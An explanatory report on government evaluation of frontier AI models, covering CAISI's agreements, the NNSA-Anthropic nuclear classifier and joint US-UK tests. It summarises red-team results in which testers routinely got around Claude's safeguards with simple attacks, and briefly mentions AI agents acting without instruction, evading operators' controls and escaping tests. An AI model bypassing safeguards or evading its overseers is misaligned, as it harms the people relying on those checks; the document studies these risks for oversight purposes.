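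Anthropic had given the government testers several versions of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with biological weapons, along with versions of the models that lacked those protections. The company described the types of weaknesses the testers found but not how many there were. It could fix some individually, but one finding led it to restructure its safeguards, because blocking a single attack would have left similar ones possible.

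The OpenAI project tested protections against an outsider who attacks an ordinary user through the user's own AI agent, while the Anthropic project tested protections against a user who tries to get dangerous help from the model. Neither project measured how much a model could contribute to an attack if it had no protections.

This sort of test suits a voluntary arrangement because the company learns of a specific fault it can repair, the repair protects its customers, and the company can tell the public about it afterwards. A finding that a model is too capable is harder to deal with, since engineers cannot remove the capability in a day. The speed of OpenAI's repair is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond if CAISI told it to hold back a product.

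One team found the two known faults in one product in a limited time. The count doesn't show how many others remained. To compare it with another product's, the public would need to know how long the team had spent and what it had tried.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering closer oversight of AI models, perhaps including approval before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. Meta, which had taken part in the Bletchley testing discussions, was not among the five companies.

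NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is more specific than the 2024 announcement. CAISI would evaluate models before and after release. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it could examine national security capabilities thoroughly. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about weapons or adversaries.

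Classified testing is a change from June 2025, when the Commerce Department described CAISI's job as leading unclassified evaluations. It lets agencies use threat models that they could not put on an unclassified computer system, but it also makes the results harder to publish. A company might learn that its model failed a classified test without learning which of the model's answers showed a dangerous capability.

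NIST said that developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced safeguards, but did not say that the agreements required it. A company could supply a reduced-safeguard model for one release and only the public version for the next, and CAISI's results for the two would then not be comparable.

The announcement also gives the only overall figure for CAISI's work, which is that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced unreleased models. NIST did not list the evaluations, and the total appears to combine tests before and after release, so readers cannot tell from it how often CAISI saw a model early enough to influence it. The figure is also hard to compare with the 30 models that British ministers had claimed by October 2025, because one model can go through several evaluations.

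| | Memoranda of August 2024 | Scale AI arrangement, February 2025 | Agreements of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The US AI Safety Institute | Scale AI | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Any model that a developer brings | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards |
| Subjects | Capabilities and safety risks, unspecified | May include mathematics, reasoning and coding | Capabilities and risks related to national security |
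| Who learns the result | The institute, which gives the developer feedback | The developer, which may share it | The government and the developer |

Other agencies contribute through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The institute founded the taskforce in November 2024 and chaired it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its first members included defence officials, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy with ten national laboratories, and Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, CISA. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

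The taskforce covered more subjects than the examples in Lutnick's statement. Its subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members were to lend specialists and technical facilities, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

This arrangement gives CAISI much of the expertise it could not hire directly. NIST's scientists are experts in measurement, not in nerve agents or foreign hackers. Through TRAINS, an agency that knows a threat can help decide which answers from a model would be worrying, while CAISI deals with the developer. Companies then have one point of contact instead of ten. NIST has not explained how the members settle disagreements, for example when one agency wants a slow test and the developer's release date allows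 only a quick one. The announcements also do not show which agency chose which task in any of the 40 evaluations.

### An agency without a law of its own

No statute establishes CAISI or defines its powers. Trump rescinded the executive order behind the original institute, but the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change of president. This was an advantage of voluntary agreements, because neither company had made its cooperation conditional on the order. The weakness is that the executive branch can redirect the agency as easily as it created it, and it did so several times in 2026.

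In April, the Department of Commerce selected Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) quoted sources who said the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The department's account gives no reason for the change.

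A government that reasonably worries about a director testing his former employer's models could usually keep him out of decisions about that company. Banning anyone from the leading developers would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests too, but the explanation the Post reported concerned only Anthropic. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If they are right, the administration's dispute with Anthropic determined who would lead the testing of all five developers' models.

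Fall stayed for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre still had no permanent director by 8 November.

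CAISI also lost much of its freedom to report on its work. The announcement of the May agreements disappeared from its website within days. Sources told CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented that order, Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the Journal's account. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the deletion, the blocked reports and the departure of both directors.

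The pause was only partial. In July, NIST published a preliminary assessment of a Chinese model that CAISI had tested with UK AISI. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers are to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained it before resuming work, and notify the government. CAISI was thus returning to a part of the loss-of-control problem that Lutnick's list of examples had left out. By then, reports of agents escaping from tests had made the risk much easier to demonstrate.

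The October document used another new name for the agency, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The old name, CAISI, is still more familiar.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both predictions are plausible, and the centre could end up with more money while the public rarely sees its findings.

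There is some evidence that CAISI's influence on products has already fallen behind. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the documents released alongside three recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The documents credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is an imperfect measure, because developers would not publish classified findings and CAISI may have focused on capabilities instead of safeguards. But both companies publicly thanked CAISI for its discoveries in September 2025, so the contrast is hard to dismiss entirely.

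### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties have taken an interest in CAISI. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) argued in June, in *CAISI Letter*, that the country's public and private capacity to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The company may want competent examiners, but it may also prefer a voluntary federal test to stricter rules.

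Congress considered making the institute permanent before its name changed. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill from Democrat Maria Cantwell, Republican Todd Young and other senators that would have given the institute a basis in law. In September, the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a similar centre within NIST. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

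These bills would mainly have protected CAISI, by giving it a statutory mandate that a commerce secretary could not rewrite in a press statement and a firmer claim on the budget. Testing would have remained voluntary, so a developer could still have declined to provide a model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would instead require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. A developer that deployed a system without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

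A penalty of that size would give the government access that, under the five agreements, depends on the companies' goodwill. It could also lead companies to withhold some of the informal help they now give evaluators, such as early warnings about a model's strengths or advice on how to bring them out. The senators assigned the programme to the Department of Energy rather than CAISI. The department already has ten national laboratories taking part in TRAINS and is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

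## Nuclear risk: a test that only the government could specify

The Department of Energy was testing an AI model for nuclear risk before CAISI signed an agreement with any developer. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began examining Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024 to find out whether they could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. In August 2025, the work produced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations automatically. Anthropic uses it to look for attempts to misuse Claude.

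### Why Anthropic could not write the test alone

To test whether a model gives dangerous answers, somebody has to know which answers are dangerous. For nuclear weapons, many of the people who know this work for the government, and the law limits what they can say.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes two people affected by this rule. In 1976, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later, the Energy Department sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on the hydrogen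 bomb. The writer had used interviews and public information, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it connected ideas nobody had previously disclosed together. A judge granted a preliminary injunction.

A language model can also combine scattered public facts, so a developer can't rule out the risk by keeping classified documents out of its training data. Zhang and Henderson think a court could well treat a model's instructions for a bomb as restricted data, the legal term for these secrets. They argue by analogy with the 1979 case, which does not bind other courts. They add that a developer's own warnings about nuclear risk might help show that it had reason to expect harm. If so, the law would give companies a reason to say less about the danger.

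The same rule makes it hard for a company to write its own test, because an accurate answer key might itself be restricted data. NNSA can write the key but cannot simply give it to the company, because even marking one answer as correct could reveal which of several public theories is right. NNSA also doesn't run Claude, see its users' conversations or build its filters.

### From secret tests to a list that Anthropic could read

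NNSA's experts began by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June 2024. When President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies in October 2024 to carry out AI safety tests in classified settings, NNSA had already been doing so for six months.

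Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public does not know whether NNSA's experts ever got a dangerous answer, or what result would have worried them. The company said only that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started work on a safeguard, a classifier for conversations about nuclear topics. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it and use it to build the classifier.

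They then had to check that the classifier worked, which raised a second secrecy problem because Anthropic did not want to give a government agency its users' conversations. Instead, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds of similar ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the process.

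The list let Anthropic use the agency's judgement without learning the secrets behind it, but the company cannot know what NNSA left out. If some indicators were too sensitive to share, the classifier might be weakest on the most dangerous subjects. Test prompts based on the agency's shareable examples would probably miss the same subjects. NNSA could look for such gaps by attacking the finished classifier in its secure environment, though neither side has described such a test.

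NNSA decided what counted as worrying, while Anthropic chose how to build the classifier, how much of Claude's traffic to run it on and which results to publish.

### What the published figures establish

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic did not give the number of harmful and benign prompts, but its percentages imply it. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. These made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). For a set of exactly 300, the results would look roughly like this:

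| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

A classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% for accuracy, so the accuracy figure is less useful than the detection rate. The detection rate's 95% Wilson interval, calculated as in the earlier example of ten attempts, runs from about 91% to 97%, so the classifier recognises most prompts of the kind that Anthropic and NNSA wrote.

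The absence of false positives is much weaker evidence, because the test included only about 80 benign prompts. With zero errors on 81 prompts, the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate extends from 0% to almost 5%. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 44% chance of making no mistakes on 81 benign prompts, yet most of its flags could be wrong in real use. If Claude's users had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten harmful ones, the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten harmful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

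The way Anthropic made the prompts may also have made the classifier look more accurate than it is. Anthropic refined the system over several rounds of testing and did not say whether the final figures came from prompts it had kept aside. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Even new prompts might have been too easy, because Anthropic described its test data as containing clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges. A spy who wants help with a weapon has good reason to sound like an engineering student or to spread the questions over many conversations.

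Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, and it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. False alarms therefore do less damage than the example above suggests, as long as the second system keeps working. But it reviews only flagged conversations, so it can't catch a harmful one that the classifier missed.

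Anthropic reported that the classifier had flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running, and offered this as evidence that the classifier catches real threats. This was a fairer trial than the synthetic test because nobody had written the prompts with the classifier in mind. However, the red-teamers' prompts were deliberately worrying, so they should be easier to spot than those of someone trying to hide. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well on real traffic but published no detection or false-positive rate for it. A detection rate would be very hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

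All of these figures come from a safeguard evaluation, so they do not show how well Claude could answer questions about nuclear weapons.

### Doubts about the danger and the test

Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is the right way to prevent nuclear misuse. Phillips and the *Progressive* writer both derived secret information from public sources long before language models. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can soon use AI to do the same, governments should perhaps concentrate on the later steps towards a weapon. Phillips thought his design showed the need for stronger safeguards on making and using plutonium. On this view, a would-be bomb-maker lacks material more than knowledge, so even a perfect classifier would prevent very little.

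This is a good argument for guarding plutonium first, but the classifier still has some use. A government or well-funded group that already had material might still need technical help, and a classifier costs far less than most other ways of stopping it. NNSA set out to test how much help Claude could give such a group, and the results are secret.

That secrecy is also a reason to doubt the test. Only NNSA and Anthropic have seen the full evidence, and both want the public to see the project as a success. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the work, because running Claude in a top secret environment for NNSA could show US intelligence agencies that the model worked there. A week before it revealed the testing in November 2024, the company had begun a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to those agencies.

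None of this shows that the test was just for show. NNSA's experts checked the labels, and Anthropic disclosed both the harmful prompts the classifier missed and its false alarms in real use. But outsiders have to trust the results. The government could reduce this problem by asking people with security clearance who had no part in the project to repeat the test and publish only whether their results agreed with the original ones.

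### The order of February 2026

On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) recounts. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, a dispute unrelated to the classifier. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump gave agencies six months to phase out its products.

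An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The statement did not mention the classifier. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would need the agency's help to update the indicators or test a new Claude model against classified knowledge. Before the dispute, the company had hoped to expand its work with the department. The order did not end all government testing of Claude, since CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was still running in May.

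Anthropic's published safety documents have since become less informative about nuclear risk. In February 2026, Anthropic still used a threshold that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 had a short section on radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons and no section on nuclear risk. The omission doesn't show that NNSA stopped testing, because the results were secret anyway and Anthropic had changed the categories in its risk policy. But the public can no longer tell from the company's main safety document whether anyone examined the model for nuclear risk.

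### Other developers

Anthropic offered the project as a blueprint for other companies and said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

Other companies could probably reproduce the engineering, since any frontier developer can train a classifier. NNSA would not need to repeat the year of red-teaming, because it already has the list of indicators and could share it with them. If it also kept a common set of test prompts, officials could compare the companies' filters. Each new model might still need its own capability evaluation in a secure environment, which would take up the time of the same few experts.

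The Frontier Model Forum has a programme that aims to develop shared threat models, evaluations and safeguards for nuclear and radiological threats. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that experts review the programme's materials before any public release, because publications on the subject could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. This caution is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to learn which companies have adopted Anthropic's method.

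Smaller developers may find it harder to get the government's help with testing. Zhang and Henderson argue that informal conversations with the government might work for a handful of large companies, but that others need a clear process for getting their models tested. They also want the government to set thresholds for when a model raises concerns about nuclear secrets.

The method does not work for models whose weights are public, because users can run their own copies without the classifier. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights themselves might count as restricted data if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. A developer that discovered this after release could not recall the copies. The government would have to test these models before release, and a capability evaluation would matter far more than a filter.

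### Biological risk

Anthropic thinks the partnership could be a model for other areas of national security. The government has since built a classified test in one of them, the cyber benchmark behind Executive Order 14409. The approach is harder to apply to biology because most of the relevant knowledge is in journals and university laboratories, and no single agency could write an authoritative list of indicators. Several agencies would have to agree on one, perhaps through the TRAINS Taskforce, and they would need advice from scientists outside government.

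A biological filter would also produce more false positives. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to design a nuclear weapon, but vaccine researchers routinely ask about dangerous viruses. Anthropic already uses real-time classifiers against biological misuse and can exempt approved users from them.

One advantage of biology's openness is that a developer can commission tests without waiting for a government to declassify anything. Anthropic developed two long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and decided that a score above 0.80 would be notable. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. On VCT, the virology test on practical laboratory work, it scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.221. Outsiders can read and debate these results, which they can't do with NNSA's findings.

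But private tests have not settled how dangerous the model is. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It applied the protections it would use for a model that could. In February, it had been similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a higher threshold, even though CAISI had red-teamed that model on biology. Anthropic said it was unsure partly because restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might use such weapons and what abilities they would need.

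## When several governments test the same model

Outsiders cannot repeat a secret test, but another government can sometimes check the result if the developer gives it the same model. Britain and the United States tested two unreleased models side by side in 2024 and published most of their findings. In September 2026, the White House asked for US agencies to be allowed to test new models first, which put future checks of this kind in doubt.

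### The partnership of April 2024

UK AISI's list of announcements dates the institute's partnership with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, as CAISI was then called) to 2 April 2024. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and let experts move between the two institutes. US AISI did not sign its first agreements with developers until August.

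US AISI benefited early from British testing of an American model. Anthropic gave UK AISI the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before its release that June. ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model* reported that UK AISI then shared its results with US AISI.

### The joint tests of Claude and o1

That autumn, both institutes had early access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and to o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They called the tests joint, though MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) more accurately described the testing of Claude as parallel.

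| Subject | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions on laboratory research | Results not published |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving machine learning models | 14 groups of tasks, over half adapted from METR, a non-profit evaluator |
| Safeguards (Claude only) | Public attacks and a public set of harmful requests | Public and private attacks; public and private requests |

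Public tasks are easier for others to repeat, and some come with scores from human competitors. Private tasks are less likely to have been in a model's training data, and their writers can base them on a particular kind of misuse. For the safeguard tests, the Home Office suggested new questions about crime and changes to existing ones. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the American side of the o1 test had help from the National Security Agency and CISA on cyber, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology.

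UK AISI also examined how Claude might work with a human attacker. When the model failed a challenge alone, staff gave it hints or corrected one of its steps. They wanted to find the least help it needed to succeed, which matters because few real attackers would leave everything to the model.

The institutes had access for "a limited period" and did not publish the number of days. Staff ran a practice set of tasks, looked for faults that might be limiting the model's performance, adjusted their prompts and then ran the full tests. The institutes gave the developers initial findings before release and published their results four weeks after Claude's release and about two weeks after o1's.

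### What the two institutes found

Both models are now far behind the frontier, so their scores matter mainly as evidence about the method. In the institutes' main measure for the cyber tests, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Of the 14 tasks that UK AISI rated as suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice, the upgraded Claude solved five (36%) and the older version four (29%). The 95% Wilson intervals, about 16% to 61% and 12% to 55%, overlap so much that the test could not establish whether the upgrade had made Claude better at hacking at that level. On US AISI's 40 challenges, the upgraded Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14.

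The American biology test showed how much a model's tools can affect its score. Claude did worse than human experts on most question sets. When US AISI let it run Python code with biology software, it slightly outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. But these questions tested ordinary research skills, and US AISI acknowledged that they did not cover knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI withheld its biology findings, so outsiders could not compare the two governments' results on one of the most worrying subjects.

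The safeguard results were much clearer. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that both institutes could routinely get around the protections they tested. UK AISI reused, unchanged, an attack it had developed against the older Claude. The new model complied with 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 98% when the testers allowed five tries. The attack barely affected Claude's accuracy on difficult science questions, so an attacker would have lost little capability by using it. Another simple attack raised Claude's compliance from 13% to 84% on harmful tasks that required tools.

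The two governments had reached the same conclusion using different attacks, which is good evidence that the weakness was real. But their report contained no threshold at which such a finding should delay a release. They also wrote that their results did not indicate whether any system was safe or appropriate to release.

On o1's cyber abilities, the two institutes' results pointed in different directions. The report on that model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives these scores for o1 and the upgraded Claude:

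| Challenges solved at least once in ten attempts | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, 40 public challenges | 35% | 45% |
| UK AISI, technical non-expert level | 90% | 79% |
| UK AISI, apprentice level | 46% | 36% |

The report's opening summary lists o1 at 46% in the last row, the same as Claude, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.

o1 looked like a more capable hacker than Claude in the American tests, but about equal or slightly worse in the British ones, where UK AISI considered the differences to be within the margin of error. The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. In the American tests, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other tested model could. A government with only one set of results would not have known how much the comparison depended on the subject.

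The scores were also hard to compare over time. Claude solved 32.5% of the American challenges in the November report and 35% in the December one, a difference of one challenge. Its score on the British apprentice tasks rose from 36% to 46%, but the number of tasks had fallen from 14 to 13. Such shifts could be due to chance, repaired tasks or changes to the software around the model.

OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its answers. The institutes wrote workarounds and reran the full tests, but they warned that a version better at using tools might have scored higher. UK AISI said it had too little time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. US AISI ended each cyber attempt after 100 messages, although o1 kept solving challenges at lengths where the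 other models had largely stopped improving.

The developers had decided which versions to supply and for how long, and they told the public little about the tests afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test and an assessment by METR. OpenAI's safety document for o1 mentions the government tests but leaves out the results.

### The international network

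The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its joint exercises have mostly been about methods.

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts not in a text it was given. Meta had already published the model's weights, so the institutes did not need to negotiate early access.

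A larger exercise in 2025 covered ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The participants translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to defeat safeguards, then gave them to two models with public weights. Human reviewers and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated grader. A test conducted only in English and graded only by a model could have missed both differences. The participants concluded that translations needed to suit the local culture and that human graders needed clearer instructions.

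A third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The members again treated the exercise mainly as a way to improve their tests rather than to judge the models.

These exercises give smaller institutes experience and a say in how others test, but not access to unreleased models. Britain has used its better access to attract partners. When UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, other countries took an interest, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, and would publish its best practice for evaluations at the institutes' July meeting. In May, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together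 on evaluation methods and share research findings.

### The dispute over who tests first

On 24 September, Politico reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Mint, the official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

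The policy may not have been as consistent as the official suggested. UK AISI received Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release. US agencies may have had them even earlier, in which case the official could be right, but Bloomberg's report in Business Standard described the request as a change of US policy.

It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had launched the model on 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico's story. In its launch announcement, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. That makes some government involvement likely but doesn't show who made the decision. The Greek news site Enikos, which carried much of Politico's account in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, reported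 that Anthropic declined to comment on the request. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The British government avoided criticising Washington. It said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that some officials had been blunter after the launch of Mythos 5.1, telling the Financial Times that the launch pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

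Anthropic had reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion, because in June the administration had ordered it to cut off foreign users from its latest models. A speaker in the House of Lords said Anthropic was given less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Parallel Parliament. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says the order came three days after the launch of Fable 5 and followed a disagreement over a possible flaw in the model's safeguards. RUSI argued that decisions about who may use frontier models were moving out of open politics and into national security. It also pointed to a new executive order that envisaged the US government previewing some models before other "trusted partners" received them.

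### Shared testing or national priority

The administration's case is easiest to understand for cyber capabilities. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government may want time to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. Each additional group of testers also gives attackers another place where they might steal access to the model or a list of unrepaired flaws. Some American tests rely on classified information that the government may not want to share even with an ally. A government that is still deciding how to respond to a model also may not want a foreign agency's findings to pressure it into a decision.

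These reasons support a short head start more strongly than they support keeping UK AISI out until after release. American and British hospitals use much of the same software, so finding a flaw early in Britain can help protect both. A group of US organisations was already using Mythos 5.1, so excluding an allied government's specialists added only limited secrecy. "National priority" would also mostly mean American priority, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States. Britain could not make an equivalent demand of OpenAI or Anthropic.

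Shared testing can also combine UK AISI's larger budget with CAISI's access to classified expertise. Smaller countries could save money by using a partner's tests instead of building their own.

Governments cannot get every benefit of shared testing from one exercise. If they divide the subjects between them, they save money but lose the independent check. Using identical tasks makes their results easier to compare, but they may repeat each other's mistakes. In the o1 test, both institutes examined the same subjects, which made the test more expensive but also informative. A second opinion is probably worth the expense when a model might be dangerous.

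On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without conflicting with the administration. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked.

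Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain had kept its early access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, but his statement did not rule out the US reviewing models first. If US agencies use most of the time before a launch, UK AISI could receive every model early and still have only a few days to test it.

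## What governments did with test results: Claude Mythos Preview and the Chinese models

Early access to a model matters only if somebody acts on what the testers find. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. At the White House's direction, CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. It could do most of this work without the developers' help because they had published the models' weights.

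### Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Mitchell reported that the company gave only about 40 organisations access because of the model's potentially dangerous hacking abilities. UK AISI published its results too late to influence that decision, but they could show whether Anthropic's caution was justified. This was worth checking because a developer may gain from describing its product as alarmingly powerful. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the institute's task as finding out whether the model was a real advance, without judging Anthropic's motives.

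The institute first gave the model hacking challenges that each tested a separate skill. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A real intruder has to combine many such skills, so the institute also used The Last Ones, its simulated 20-hour attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network.

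Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 11% to 60%. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 with the same number of attempts and budget of 100 million tokens.

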